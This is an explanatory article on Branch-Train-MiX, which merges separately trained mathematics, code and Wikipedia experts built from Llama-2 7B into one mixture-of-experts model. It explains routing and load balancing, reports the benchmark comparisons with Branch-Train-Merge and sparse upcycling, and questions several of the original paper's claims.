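# Branch-Train-MiX: merging separately trained domain experts into one mixture-of-experts model

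## Background: training experts apart, and the Branch-Train-Merge method

Branch-Train-MiX (BTX) is a method for building one large language model out of several separately trained ones. Sukhbaatar, Golovneva and colleagues at Meta introduced it in *Branch-Train-MiX* (2024). They made copies of a pretrained model, called the seed model, and trained each copy alone on one domain, such as mathematics or code, to produce a domain expert. They then joined the experts into a single network and trained it briefly on all the data.

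BTX combines two older lines of work, the mixture-of-experts architecture and the Branch-Train-Merge (BTM) training method. Its first two stages and most of its name come from BTM.

### Transformer layers, expert modules and routers

A language model predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Nearly all large models are transformers, which turn each token into a list of numbers and update that list through a stack of layers. The model then uses the result to assign a probability to every possible next token. Each transformer layer has two main parts, which are also called layers. The self-attention layer updates a token's numbers using the tokens before it, so "bank" gets different numbers after "river" than after "savings". The feedforward layer then processes each token separately and holds most of the parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

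An ordinary, or "dense", model uses every parameter to process every token. In a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model, each layer has several alternative feedforward modules, called expert modules, and a router, which is a small learned function that scores the modules for each token. Under top-k routing, only the k highest-scoring modules run, and the layer adds their outputs, weighted by score. With four modules and k = 2, each token uses half of the feedforward parameters. All of an MoE model's parameters must fit in memory, but each token uses only some of them, called the active parameters. Developers can therefore increase the total number of parameters substantially with little change in the computation per token.

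The word "expert" has two meanings here. A domain expert is a complete language model that could work on its own, while an expert module is part of one layer and need not correspond to any subject a person would recognise.

### Why ordinary training has to synchronise

Training changes a model's parameters in small steps. At each step the model predicts a batch of text, and the training program computes a gradient, which gives the direction to change each parameter to improve the prediction. This would take far too long on a single processor, so developers spread the work over many GPUs. In the usual arrangement, described in *DEMix Layers* (Gururangan, Lewis and colleagues, 2021), every GPU holds a copy of the model and computes a gradient from its own batch. The GPUs then average their gradients and all make the same update. Without this averaging, each copy would adapt to its own share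 of the text, and the run would produce many different models instead of one.

When a model is too big for one GPU, a group of GPUs holds each copy. With N groups, the update still needs the average of all their gradients, (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_N)/N, so losing any one group interrupts training, as *SPARe* (2026) explains. *SCOUT* (2026) observes that one delayed component can also leave many healthy processors idle while they continue to cost money.

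This matters more at larger scales. In *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026), Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, mostly at Meta, lost only 3 to 5% of training time on a job with about 32,000 GPUs. At 100,000 GPUs, they estimated a failure every 18 minutes and a recovery time of up to 10 minutes, which leaves as little as 44% of the time for training. Their method still exchanges gradients but lets healthy groups of GPUs continue while a failed group restarts, which raised the useful share to 80%. Giving up synchronisation altogether is the most extreme of several options, since methods such as *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) synchronise periodically instead of at every step.

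That extreme is embarrassingly parallel training. In computing, work is embarrassingly parallel if it splits into runs that exchange nothing until they finish. When language models are trained this way, a hardware failure delays only one run, and the runs can happen at different times, in different buildings, or one after another on the same few machines. The difficulty comes afterwards, in making use of several models that were trained separately.

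### How Branch-Train-Merge works

Li, Gururangan and colleagues proposed an answer in *Branch-Train-Merge* (BTM), published in August 2022. They started from DEMix, the design in the 2021 paper. DEMix gives every transformer layer one feedforward module per domain and sends each training document to a module based on its source, such as court opinions, medical papers or Reddit comments. GPUs that handle different domains need not exchange gradients for these modules, but they still have to synchronise everything else, since all domains share the self-attention layers. BTM removes the need to synchronise by giving each domain a whole model.

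The procedure begins with a seed phase, which trains one model in the ordinary synchronised way on a mixed body of text. Branching then copies this model once per domain. Each copy trains independently on its own domain, with the usual objective of predicting the next token. Despite its name, the merge step only adds the finished expert to a set, leaving its parameters unchanged. To add a domain later, the developer starts a new expert from a weighted average of the existing ones, favouring those most relevant to the new data, then trains it and adds it to the set. The older experts do not change, so the set as a whole avoids catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities when a model trains further on narrow data.

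Using the set on a piece of text means running the experts side by side and averaging their predictions:

p(x) = w₁·p₁(x) + w₂·p₂(x) + … + wₙ·pₙ(x)

Here pⱼ(x) is the probability that expert j gives to x as the next token, and wⱼ is the estimated probability that the text so far belongs to domain j. Suppose a set has one legal and one medical expert, and the text so far is estimated to be 80% likely to be legal. If the legal expert gives "plaintiff" a probability of 0.5 and the medical expert gives it 0.1, the set gives it 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.42.

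BTM computes the weights using Bayes' rule, a technique it inherited from DEMix. Each expert's weight is proportional to the probability it gave to the preceding text, multiplied by a prior estimate of how common its domain is. If a legal expert and a medical expert have equal priors, and the legal expert gave the preceding text four times the probability that the medical one did, their weights are 0.8 and 0.2. Li and colleagues estimated the prior from 100 sample passages of the target domain, about 100,000 tokens, and then held it fixed, so the method needs a small amount of data from the domain where it will be used.

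The compute needed to run every expert grows in proportion to their number, which *Training-Free Dynamic Upcycling of Expert Language Models* (2026) still cites as a drawback of BTM. Weight averaging needs less compute. Each parameter of a new model is the weighted mean of the corresponding parameters in the experts, so the result is no bigger or slower than a single expert. But unlike averaging predictions, which leaves every trained network intact, averaging parameters produces a network that nobody has trained, and there is no general reason to expect it to work.

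### What the experiments found

Li and colleagues trained on eight domains and tested on those eight and on eight new ones, including GitHub code and research papers on COVID-19. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability that a model assigns to each actual next token. A perplexity of 14.6 means that predicting the next token was as hard, on average, as picking among 14.6 equally likely tokens, so lower is better. All the models received the same number of updates, and BTM used half of its updates for the seed phase unless the table states otherwise. The table below gives the average perplexities with 1.3 billion parameters per expert.

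| Model | Eight training domains | Eight new domains | All sixteen |
|---|---|---|---|
| BTM, averaging predictions | 13.0 | 16.3 | 14.6 |
| BTM without a seed phase | 13.3 | 17.8 | 15.6 |
| DEMix | 13.7 | 17.6 | 15.6 |
| One ordinary model | 14.2 | 18.4 | 16.3 |
| BTM procedure on random splits of the data | 17.4 | 20.4 | 18.9 |

BTM's advantage in this set-up comes from specialisation rather than size, although its eight experts hold 10.4 billion parameters between them and the ordinary model holds 1.3 billion. When the researchers followed the same procedure with the same number of parameters but divided the documents at random, the result was worse than the single ordinary model (bottom row). The comparison does favour BTM in another respect, because it equalises the computation used in training but ignores the computation needed to use the models, which is about eight times greater for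 the full BTM set.

Averaging the experts' parameters produces a single model that takes the same compute to run as the ordinary model, but its quality depends heavily on how much each expert counts in the average. On the training domains, an average weighted by the estimated domain probabilities reached a perplexity of 13.4, better than the ordinary model's 14.2. A uniform average of the same eight experts reached 18.0, worse than the ordinary model. When Li and colleagues left out the seed phase in tests on smaller models, averaging failed, with perplexities in the thousands. Those experts had all started from the same random parameters, so experts need some shared training as well as a common starting point for averaging to work. This matters for BTX because it averages its experts' self-attention layers.

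Averaging predictions depended far less on the seed phase. Results varied little whether that phase took 20% or 80% of the updates, and with the smallest models, averaged predictions beat the ordinary model even when the seed was trained only on JavaScript code. *Optimal Splitting of Language Models from Mixtures to Specialized Domains*, by Seto, Ablin and colleagues at Apple (2026), fits a formula for how long the shared phase should last. For models of 1.3 billion parameters, 16 domains and a total budget of 720 billion tokens, the formula put the split at 340 billion tokens. At 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters, models split at the predicted point beat models trained jointly throughout by 1.5 to 2% on question-answering tests. Skipping the shared phase did much worse at 1.3 billion parameters but worked best for models a tenth of that size, which had ample data for their capacity. The best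 time to branch seems to depend on both model size and budget, so the 50% used in the BTM experiments is not a general rule.

At 1.3 billion parameters, the separate runs made 33% more updates per second than synchronised training on the same number of GPUs; at 125 million, they made 5% more. These figures cover only the phase after branching. If half of the updates belong to a synchronised seed phase, training at the larger size takes about an eighth less time overall. A small laboratory would probably benefit more from needing fewer GPUs at once, since no separate run used more than 16, while the ordinary model needed 128.

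Li and colleagues then scaled up to 64 domains, adding experts in four rounds. The full set took 2,565 GPU-hours to train and roughly matched the perplexity of an ordinary 1.3-billion-parameter model that took 6,144, a ratio the paper rounds to 2.5. The experts could match it with less compute partly because the ordinary model's average performance on each domain got worse as the number of domains grew. The set was much larger, with 22.4 billion parameters in total, but running only the eight most relevant experts gave almost the same result as running all 64. These models were small even for 2022, and perplexity is only an indirect measure of how useful a model is.

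### Where domains come from

BTM relies on labels that record where each document came from, but most text collected from the web has none. In *Scaling Expert Language Models with Unsupervised Domain Discovery*, Gururangan, Li and colleagues (2023) instead sorted documents into equal-sized clusters by vocabulary and trained one expert per cluster. When running the model, they weighted the experts by how close the current text was to each cluster's centre, which also removed the need for the sample passages that BTM requires in advance. Random clusters again did worse than one ordinary model. With 16 vocabulary-based clusters and only the best four experts running, 1.3-billion-parameter experts matched an ordinary 6.7-billion-parameter model with 3.5 times less training computation.

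The same study also tested sparse upcycling, which turns an ordinary model into an MoE model by duplicating its feedforward layers and training the result jointly. The upcycled model performed best at small budgets, but fell behind even the ordinary model as the budget grew, and finally became unstable. This is weak evidence against MoE models in general, because it comes from one implementation with one set of training settings, and the researchers suspected that the change of data after pretraining was to blame.

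More specialisation is not always better. In the 2023 experiments, the best number of clusters rose with the amount of training data, because too many clusters left each expert with too little text. *Breaking the Curse of Multilinguality with Cross-lingual Expert Language Models* (Blevins, Limisiewicz and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar result for languages. Eight experts, each trained on a pair of related languages, beat sixteen single-language experts on every language except Swahili, which the clustering had paired with Vietnamese.

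### Removable experts, but no single model

BTM's experts share no parameters, so deleting an expert also removes the influence of its training data, provided that the seed model never saw that data. Li and colleagues tested this on their smallest models by removing the matching expert for each domain in turn. A large rise in perplexity is the desired result. The average rose by 13.6 points with a seed trained only on JavaScript and by 9.4 with a seed trained on all eight domains, which is consistent with the second seed having kept some of what the deletion was meant to remove. DEMix could not guarantee removal, because its shared self-attention layers had trained on data from every domain. BTM's guarantee does not fully hold in later rounds either, because an expert that starts from an average of earlier experts inherits something from their data, and deleting the earlier experts does not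 undo that. Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) later built removal into an MoE model with *FlexOlmo*.

Because BTM keeps the experts apart, it ends with a collection of models and a rule for averaging them. Sukhbaatar and colleagues regard this as the method's main drawback, since developers turn a pretrained model into an assistant by finetuning it on example answers and then applying reinforcement learning from human feedback, and both steps adjust a single network. Weight averaging produces a single network, but the version that worked weighted the experts to suit a particular target domain, and the version that favoured no domain did worse than the ordinary model. Averaging predictions combines the experts only after each has processed the whole text alone. The experts therefore have no learned connections to one another inside the network, and Shi and colleagues mainly attribute the weaker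 results of such averaging in their own tests to this lack.

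## How BTX turns several models into one

Sukhbaatar and colleagues started from Llama-2 7B, a model of about 7 billion parameters that Meta released in 2023. They trained one copy on mathematics, one on code and one on Wikipedia. They then merged these three domain experts with the original Llama-2 7B, a generalist intended to preserve general knowledge in the merged model. All four models have the same architecture, so each parameter in one has a counterpart in the same position in the others.

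### The merge, step by step

BTX keeps each model's feedforward layers whole and uses them as expert modules. The first layer of the merged model contains the first feedforward layer from each of the four models, the second layer contains their second feedforward layers, and so on.

Each remaining parameter in the merged model is the plain mean of the four corresponding parameters. This applies to the self-attention layers, a few smaller parts, and the embeddings, which turn each token into its initial list of numbers. Sukhbaatar and colleagues assumed that self-attention layers specialise less by domain than feedforward layers do. They did not test this assumption, and Li and colleagues had obtained poor results in 2022 when they uniformly averaged whole models. Later evidence supports the assumption only weakly. *Training-Free Dynamic Upcycling of Expert Language Models* reports that attention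 parameters were only slightly more alike across experts than feedforward parameters, and Zhang, Gritsch and colleagues (2024), in *BAM! Just Like That*, reached lower perplexity than BTX by keeping each expert's attention layers separate.

The only new parts are the routers, one per layer. Each is a matrix that turns a token's list of numbers into one score per module. Llama-2 7B has 32 layers and uses 4,096 numbers per token, so routers for four modules add 32 × 4 × 4,096 parameters, or about half a million, a negligible addition to a model with billions. Software that offers "BTX" may route tokens differently. *MixtureKit* (Chamma, El Herraoui and Shang, 2025) describes an open-source toolkit whose BTX option puts a separate router at each of three matrix multiplications inside the feedforward layer, so a token can pass through pieces of several experts' layers. Meta's arrangement, with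 one choice for the whole feedforward layer, is called "Traditional MoE" in that toolkit.

The merged model works poorly at first because its routers start with random parameters and its parts have not yet been trained together. *Training-Free Dynamic Upcycling of Expert Language Models* tested ways of merging four experts of 1 billion parameters each, scoring the results on a scale where 100 means matching each domain's own expert in perplexity. With random routers, the merged model scored 79.1, about the same as a plain average of the four experts (79.2). Training only the routers for 100 steps raised the score to 92.1. A version that always used the module from the text's own domain scored 93.7. Its remaining shortfall must come from the averaged layers, which are the only difference between it and the domain experts.

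In BTX, joint finetuning trains the whole merged model to predict the next token on data from all four sources. About 40% of the data was code, 30% mathematics, 19% Llama-2's general pretraining data and 10% Wikipedia. The main run used 80 billion tokens, but most tests of individual design choices used 10 billion.

A developer can divide the training budget between separate training and joint finetuning in any proportion. Two older methods each put all of it into one stage. BTM uses only separate training, though it also keeps the models whole instead of merging them. Sparse upcycling, which *Sparse Upcycling* (Komatsuzaki, Lee-Thorp and colleagues, 2022) introduced, uses only joint training. Its expert modules start out identical and become different only because the router sends them different tokens. Sukhbaatar and colleagues compared BTX with both methods but did not search for the best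 division of the budget.

### How a token passes through a merged layer

For a token with the current list of numbers x, the merged feedforward layer computes

FF_MoE(x) = g₁(Wx)·FF₁(x) + g₂(Wx)·FF₂(x) + … + g_N(Wx)·FF_N(x)

Here FFᵢ is expert module i, W is the router's matrix, Wx is the list of scores, and g turns the scores into weights. BTX uses top-2 routing by default:

g(Wx) = SoftMax(TopK(Wx)), with k = 2

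TopK keeps only the two highest scores. Softmax then raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of the two, so the weights are positive and add up to 1.

Suppose the router gives the mathematics module a score of 2.0, the code module 1.0, the general module 0.1 and the Wikipedia module −1.0. Only the two highest-scoring modules, mathematics and code, run. The mathematics module's weight is e² / (e² + e¹) = 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or about 0.73, and the code module gets the remaining 0.27. The layer's output is 0.73 times the mathematics module's output plus 0.27 times the code module's output.

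*RouterInterp* (2026) describes a standard MoE layer as applying softmax to all the scores before selecting the top ones. In this example, that order would give weights of about 0.64 and 0.23, which total only 0.87. The BTX order keeps the total at 1, so four identical modules would reproduce the original layer's output exactly. This seems sensible for modules taken from working models, where each feedforward layer always ran at full weight.

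The router chooses modules separately for every token in every layer. A token can use the mathematics and code modules in one layer and the Wikipedia and general modules in the next. BTM averages only its experts' final predictions, so it can never give a word a higher probability than the highest one any expert gives. BTX doesn't have this limit because it mixes the modules' outputs inside the network, and later layers process the mixture.

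### How large the merged model is

The merged model has 6.7 billion active parameters when one module runs in each layer, the same as the seed model. It has 11.1 billion with two modules and 19.7 billion with all four. Going from one module to four adds 13.0 billion, so each set of modules (one per layer) holds about 4.3 billion parameters. The other 2.4 billion of the original 6.7 billion are in the averaged parts, which every token uses. Four separate models would need almost 27 billion parameters, so averaging saves about 7 billion.

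Sukhbaatar and colleagues write that the merged model "will not significantly increase inference FLOPs compared to the seed model", where FLOPs are the arithmetic operations needed to run it. That is true if one module runs per layer, but the default is two, which means 66% more active parameters than the seed model and roughly that much more arithmetic per token. Elsewhere they describe the active size of their MoE models as similar to that of Llama-2 13B, which is a fairer comparison. Memory use also roughly triples. BTX still needs less computation than BTM with the same number of experts. BTM runs two complete models, including both sets of attention layers, so it uses 13.4 billion active parameters, compared with 11.1 billion for BTX.

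### Choosing a routing method

The tests of individual design choices use the average score on five benchmarks: GSM8K (school arithmetic word problems), HumanEval (short programming problems), Natural Questions (factual questions), ARC-Challenge (school science) and MMLU (exam questions in many subjects). Llama-2 7B averages 26.8 on these five, so any variant that scores lower is worse than the model it started from.

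| Routing method | Active parameters (billions) | Score after 10 billion tokens | Score after 40 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch (one module) | 6.7 | 24.7 | not reported |
| Sampled top-1 (one module) | 6.7 | 33.0 | 35.3 |
| Top-2 | 11.1 | 34.6 | 35.9 |
| All four modules | 19.7 | 35.8 | 37.3 |

Running all four modules gave the best scores but took the most compute. Sampled top-1 runs only one module, so the merged model takes about as much compute to run as the seed model. During training, it adds random noise to the routing scores so that a lower-scoring module is sometimes chosen and can improve. It trailed top-2, the default, by 1.6 points after 10 billion training tokens and by 0.6 after 40 billion. It also takes less compute to train, so the compute used for 80 billion tokens with top-2 was enough for 160 billion with sampled top-1. At those lengths, top-2 scored 37.3 and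 sampled top-1 scored 36.9.

Switch routing, from *Switch Transformers* (Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer, 2021), scored below the seed model. Switch limits how many tokens each module can accept, and the excess skthe feedforward layer. With four modules and the limit that Sukhbaatar and colleagues set, each module could take at most 37.5% of the tokens in a batch. If all tokens preferred the same module, 62.5% of them would skip the layer. Fedus and colleagues also trained the router to spread tokens evenly, so typically fewer than 1% of their tokens skipped the layer, but the BTX comparison left out that extra training for every method. Skipped tokens may well explain part of the low score, so the result is weak evidence against Switch routing as its inventors used it.

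### Keeping every module in use

Under top-k routing, a neglected module tends to stay neglected. If it never ranks among the top two, it never runs, and training has no signal with which to improve it. The usual remedy is load balancing, which adds a penalty for uneven use to the training objective. BTX uses a penalty similar to the one in *Switch Transformers*, computed in each layer:

L = α · N · (u₁p₁ + u₂p₂ + … + u_Np_N)

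N is the number of modules, and uᵢ is the average weight that module i receives across the batch, where its weight counts as zero whenever the module is not in the top two. pᵢ is the average weight it would receive if the softmax covered all the scores. The constant α sets the strength of the penalty, and BTX uses 0.01.

When four modules share the work evenly, every u and every p is 1/4. The sum is then 4 × 1/16 = 1/4, and the penalty is α × 4 × 1/4 = α. If one module takes all the weight, its u and p are both 1 and the others are 0, so the penalty is 4α.

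Modules can be used evenly overall even if each domain favours different ones. If each token went entirely to the module from its own domain, the mix of data in BTX's joint finetuning would give a penalty of about 1.2α, only slightly above the value for even use. This holds only if the averages cover a batch that mixes domains. *Seeing but Not Thinking* (2026) explains that a small batch often comes from a single domain, and that balancing within it pushes that domain's tokens evenly across all modules, which prevents specialisation.

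Without load balancing, the BTX routers relied heavily on the mathematics module for every kind of task and hardly used the code module, even though code was the largest part of the finetuning data. About a sixth of the mathematics expert's training data was code, which may be why its module could replace the code module. With load balancing, the code module became the most used on both programming and mathematics tasks.

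The table shows how this and the other changes affected scores after 10 billion tokens.

| Variant | GSM8K | HumanEval | Average of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| BTX with load balancing | 29.8 | 27.4 | 34.7 |
| No load balancing | 34.6 | 19.5 | 34.6 |
| No load balancing, expert modules frozen | 34.8 | 18.3 | 34.7 |
| Half-size modules, four of eight running | 29.6 | 26.8 | 34.5 |
| Half-size modules, two of eight running | 22.0 | 20.1 | 28.0 |
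| Blended modules | 13.9 | 17.1 | 22.2 |

Load balancing left the average almost unchanged, but it raised the programming score on HumanEval by 7.9 points and lowered the arithmetic score on GSM8K by 4.8. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so its gain amounts to 13 more correct answers, and Sukhbaatar and colleagues report no repeated runs. The matching change in routing makes chance a less likely explanation, but the exact sizes of the gain and loss are uncertain.

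### Freezing, splitting and blending the modules

Freezing the expert modules during joint finetuning made almost no difference, even though they hold about 17.3 billion of the 19.7 billion parameters. Sukhbaatar and colleagues concluded that the experts had already learned enough about their domains and that joint finetuning mainly trains the routers and the averaged layers. However, they ran this test without load balancing, when the code module was almost unused, so it cannot show whether further training would have helped that module once the router was using it.

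The researchers also tried giving the router more, smaller modules to choose from, but this didn't improve the score. A feedforward layer computes a list of intermediate values and then combines them into its output, so splitting that list in half gives two smaller modules whose outputs add up to the original output. Splitting all four experts this way gives eight half-size modules per layer. Running four of them takes the same computation as the default and gave about the same score. Running two takes the same computation as one full module but scored only 28.0, compared with 33.0 for sampled top-1 with full modules.

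The blending test checked whether modules work better without domains. *Mixtral of Experts* (2024) had suggested the possibility by describing an MoE model whose modules showed no obvious preference for topics. The model routed research papers, biology abstracts and philosophy texts to them in very similar proportions. Sukhbaatar and colleagues cut each expert's feedforward layer into four parts and built each new module from one part of every expert, so that all the modules contained equal shares of every domain. The average score fell to 22.2, below the seed model's.

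The poor result mainly shows that 10 billion tokens of joint finetuning could not repair feedforward layers that had been split across blended modules. It does not settle whether domain-specific modules are better in general. Each expert's layer had been trained as a unit, and with two of four blended modules running, a token could use only half of any expert's layer. With the half-size modules, four ran at once, so the router could reassemble two complete layers.

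### Which modules the tokens used

After training with load balancing, the routers' choices partly matched the original domains. Programming tasks mostly used the code module, and factual questions mostly used the Wikipedia module. The common-sense and science questions that Sukhbaatar and colleagues group as reasoning tasks used the mathematics and general modules about equally. Each layer has its own router, but these proportions varied only slightly in the first few layers and hardly at all after that.

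The model sent the school arithmetic in GSM8K mostly to the code and general modules, but used the mathematics module more for MATH, a harder benchmark. Sukhbaatar and colleagues suggest that simple word problems need common sense and basic arithmetic more than advanced mathematics. That may be part of the explanation, but it fits poorly with the load-balancing test, in which the version that relied on the mathematics module scored 4.8 points higher on GSM8K. The penalty for uneven use may have pushed arithmetic away from the module that handled it best.

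Training a module on a domain makes the merged model more likely to use it for that domain but does not guarantee it. The code module was almost unused in one version of BTX and was the most used module for mathematics in another, although both versions started from the same experts. Names such as "code module" refer to where the parameters came from and do not reliably indicate what the merged model uses them for.

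Models can also develop domain specialisation without separate training. Citing the Mixtral result, Sukhbaatar and colleagues wrote in 2024 that it did not seem to emerge naturally when MoE models train as a whole, but more recent models suggest otherwise. *Let's Scale Step by Step* (2026) measured how routing varied across English, mathematics, code and other languages, and found that modules could be used evenly overall but still clearly more in some domains than in others.

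## What Meta's experiments found and what the training cost

Sukhbaatar and colleagues used short runs and five benchmarks to test routing and load balancing. For their main comparison, they trained for longer and tested on twelve benchmarks. They trained the mathematics expert on 201 billion tokens, the code expert on 210 billion and the Wikipedia expert on 42 billion, because Wikipedia has less text. Joint finetuning added 80 billion tokens, for a total of 533 billion.

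Two of the benchmarks test mathematics (GSM8K and the harder MATH), two test programming (HumanEval and MBPP) and two test factual knowledge (Natural Questions and TriviaQA). Five test common sense and school science, which the researchers call reasoning (ARC-Easy, ARC-Challenge, SIQA, PIQA and WinoGrande). The last is MMLU, the collection of exam questions. All scores are percentages of correct answers.

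### What the experts gained and lost

The table compares the merged model with the four models that went into it, on the seven benchmarks for which Sukhbaatar and colleagues report the experts' scores.

| Benchmark | Llama-2 7B (seed) | Mathematics expert | Code expert | Wikipedia expert | BTX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 14.7 | 39.5 | 12.0 | 11.7 | 37.1 |
| MATH | 2.5 | 18.8 | 4.0 | 3.1 | 17.8 |
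| HumanEval | 12.8 | 25.0 | 31.7 | 11.0 | 28.7 |
| MBPP | 20.8 | 33.6 | 40.2 | 15.2 | 39.4 |
| Natural Questions | 16.4 | 14.4 | 11.5 | 21.8 | 24.8 |
| TriviaQA | 58.5 | 37.1 | 29.9 | 57.2 | 57.1 |
| MMLU | 46.1 | 52.0 | 39.6 | 43.1 | 52.5 |

Separate training produced large gains and severe forgetting. The mathematics expert's score rose from 14.7 to 39.5 on GSM8K but fell from 58.5 to 37.1 on TriviaQA. The code expert's TriviaQA score fell even more. The Wikipedia expert gained 5.4 points on Natural Questions but got slightly worse at TriviaQA, which also tests factual knowledge.

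The merged model kept most of the gains and avoided nearly all of the forgetting. Using the best of the four models for each of these seven benchmarks would give an average of 37.5. BTX averaged 36.8 without requiring that choice, and the seed averaged 24.5. BTX beat the best of the four on only two benchmarks, MMLU and Natural Questions. The merge probably contributed little to the Natural Questions gain, because an ordinary model trained on the same data scored 24.0 on that benchmark. On this evidence, the merge mainly combines the experts' existing abilities in one model.

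### The main comparison

Sukhbaatar and colleagues compared BTX with the seed and with five alternatives:

- Llama-2 13B is a larger model from the same family, with no further training.
- Ordinary continued training keeps Llama-2 7B as one dense model and trains it on the same 533 billion tokens as BTX, with the specialist text first and the joint finetuning mixture last.
- BTM uses the same four experts without joint finetuning. For each input, it runs the two experts whose training data is most similar in vocabulary.
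- Sparse upcycling with equal data uses the same 533 billion tokens, again with the specialist text first.
- Sparse upcycling with equal GPU time trains on the joint finetuning mixture throughout, for about as many GPU-days as BTX. A GPU-day is one GPU working for one day.

The average of twelve in the table is the figure Sukhbaatar and colleagues report. The last column shows an average recalculated with equal weight for each of the five categories.

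| Model | Mathematics | Code | Knowledge | Reasoning | MMLU | Average of twelve | Equal weight per category |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B (seed) | 8.6 | 16.8 | 37.4 | 63.3 | 46.1 | 40.7 | 34.4 |
| BTM | 21.5 | 36.6 | 26.9 | 61.2 | 44.3 | 43.4 | 38.1 |
| Ordinary continued training | 18.3 | 25.8 | 39.6 | 63.3 | 49.8 | 44.5 | 39.4 |
| Llama-2 13B (larger model) | 16.3 | 24.5 | 40.0 | 66.1 | 52.8 | 45.4 | 39.9 |
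| Sparse upcycling, equal data | 28.1 | 34.7 | 34.0 | 62.3 | 51.1 | 46.3 | 42.0 |
| Sparse upcycling, equal GPU time | 28.2 | 30.7 | 41.3 | 62.9 | 52.1 | 47.3 | 43.0 |
| BTX, one module per layer | 26.4 | 31.5 | 40.1 | 63.7 | 53.2 | 47.3 | 43.0 |
| BTX, two modules per layer | 27.4 | 34.0 | 41.0 | 63.5 | 52.5 | 47.9 | 43.7 |

The models rank in the same order whether the average weights benchmarks or categories equally. Weighting categories equally raises BTX's lead over Llama-2 13B from 2.5 points to 3.7, because mathematics and code then count for more and reasoning counts for less. Reasoning supplies five of the twelve benchmarks, and the models differ least there.

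These scores are low by current standards. BTX scored 37.1 on GSM8K, while a model assembled from 7-billion-parameter experts in *Train Separately, Merge Together* (2026) scored about 81, though its base model already scored 40. The differences between methods in the 2024 experiments are still informative, but several are harder to interpret than they appear in the table.

Llama-2 13B had no extra training on mathematics or code, so BTX's advantage in those categories partly reflects its extra training data. Ordinary continued training also lifted the 7B model above the 13B model in both categories. Sukhbaatar and colleagues state that BTX beats Llama-2 13B on everything except reasoning, but the default version also scored 0.3 points lower on MMLU.

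Ordinary continued training is a closer comparison, although the default BTX model has more active parameters. The version of BTX that runs one module per layer has the same number of active parameters as the continued-training model and still scores 2.8 points higher, but it had an extra 80 billion tokens of joint finetuning.

The order of the training data may also have favoured BTX. The two models trained to match BTX's data went through 453 billion tokens of specialist text before the general pretraining data returned. One of them, an upcycled model, ended with a knowledge score of 34.0, below the seed model's 37.4. Another upcycled model, which had general data in its mixture from the start, scored 41.3 on knowledge and had a higher overall average after training on less than half as many tokens. The same order may have held back ordinary continued training, which Sukhbaatar and colleagues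 did not test with general data mixed in throughout. BTX's 3.4-point lead over continued training could therefore overstate its advantage.

### The comparison with BTM

In Sukhbaatar and colleagues' results, BTM scored higher than BTX on code, 36.6 to 34.0, and led on both programming benchmarks. It also led by 0.4 points on WinoGrande. These results contradict the claim in their introduction that BTX outperforms BTM on all tasks.

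BTX beat BTM on average mostly because BTM did so badly on factual knowledge. BTM scored 38.5 on TriviaQA, although one of its four experts was the unchanged seed model, which scores 58.5 alone. Running only the most similar expert gave 38.0, so the vocabulary comparison must often have picked the mathematics or code expert for general questions. A better way of choosing experts might have closed much of the gap without merging them.

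BTM also had no joint finetuning, so it was trained on 80 billion fewer tokens. The full BTX procedure produced a better generalist than this version of BTM, but the comparison doesn't separate the effects of merging the layers, the learned router and the additional training.

### Equal GPU time

The most demanding test of BTX is the comparison with sparse upcycling at equal GPU time. Both methods produce an MoE model of the same size and shape, so the comparison tests whether training the experts separately was worthwhile. The token counts, times and scores in this table come from Sukhbaatar and colleagues, and the other three rows are estimates calculated from their figures.

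| | BTX | Sparse upcycling |
|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 533 billion | 252 billion |
| GPU-days | 926 | 1,007 |
| Training time in days | 7.8 | 7.9 |
| Tokens per GPU-day | 576 million | 250 million |
| Mean active parameters per token | 7.4 billion | 11.1 billion |
| Arithmetic operations | 2.4 × 10²² | 1.7 × 10²² |
| Average score | 47.9 | 47.3 |

BTX processed more than twice as much text as upcycling in slightly less GPU time, but its average score was only 0.6 points higher. About four-fifths of that lead comes from the two programming benchmarks. On the other ten, BTX led by an average of 0.15 points, though upcycling scored 3.0 points higher on GSM8K.

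BTX led upcycling on HumanEval by 2.5 points, or four problems out of 164. Sukhbaatar and colleagues do not report repeated runs or error bars, so the best guide to chance variation is other people's experiments. Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, trained ten models with the architecture of Llama-2 7B that differed only in their random starting parameters. Their HumanEval scores had a standard deviation of 1.75 points, so a gap of 2.5 points between two such runs would be unremarkable. BTX's lead on MBPP was larger, at 4.2 points, but Madaan and colleagues did not include that benchmark.

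Averages over many benchmarks vary less than individual scores. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025), three copies of a partly trained model completed the last tenth of their training on different data, and their ten-task averages had a standard deviation of about 0.1 points. None of those tasks involved programming or mathematical word problems, so the twelve-benchmark average probably varies somewhat more. The 0.6-point lead is probably real, but it is small and comes mostly from code. The methods were also close in two later comparisons. In *Drop-Upcycling* (2025), by Nakamura, Akiba and colleagues, BTX led by 1.2 points after 300 billion more training tokens. In *DivMoE* (2026), the final training losses were 1.63 for BTX and 1.65 for upcycling.

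### Where the extra speed came from

BTX processed 2.3 times as many tokens per GPU-day as sparse upcycling. Part of the reason is simply that its tokens needed less arithmetic. During separate training, each token used the 6.7 billion parameters of a dense model, and only the last 80 billion tokens went through the merged model with its 11.1 billion active parameters. The average over the whole run is

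(453 × 6.7 + 80 × 11.1) / 533 ≈ 7.4 billion.

Upcycling used 11.1 billion active parameters throughout, about 1.5 times as many. That leaves another factor of roughly 1.5 (2.3 divided by 1.5) for everything else, including communication between GPUs and the overhead of running an MoE model. This split is an estimate because it assumes that computation grows in proportion to active parameters.

The second factor depends on the software. Sukhbaatar and colleagues used a simple MoE implementation that did not, for example, place different expert modules on different GPUs. They note that a more efficient implementation could speed up both methods. It would help upcycling more, because upcycling trains an MoE model from start to finish. BTX's advantage in tokens per GPU-day would then shrink towards 1.5.

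BTX led upcycling by 0.6 points while performing about 40% more operations. It made better use of the same hardware, which matters to anyone paying for GPU time, but the experiment does not show that it learns more from each operation.

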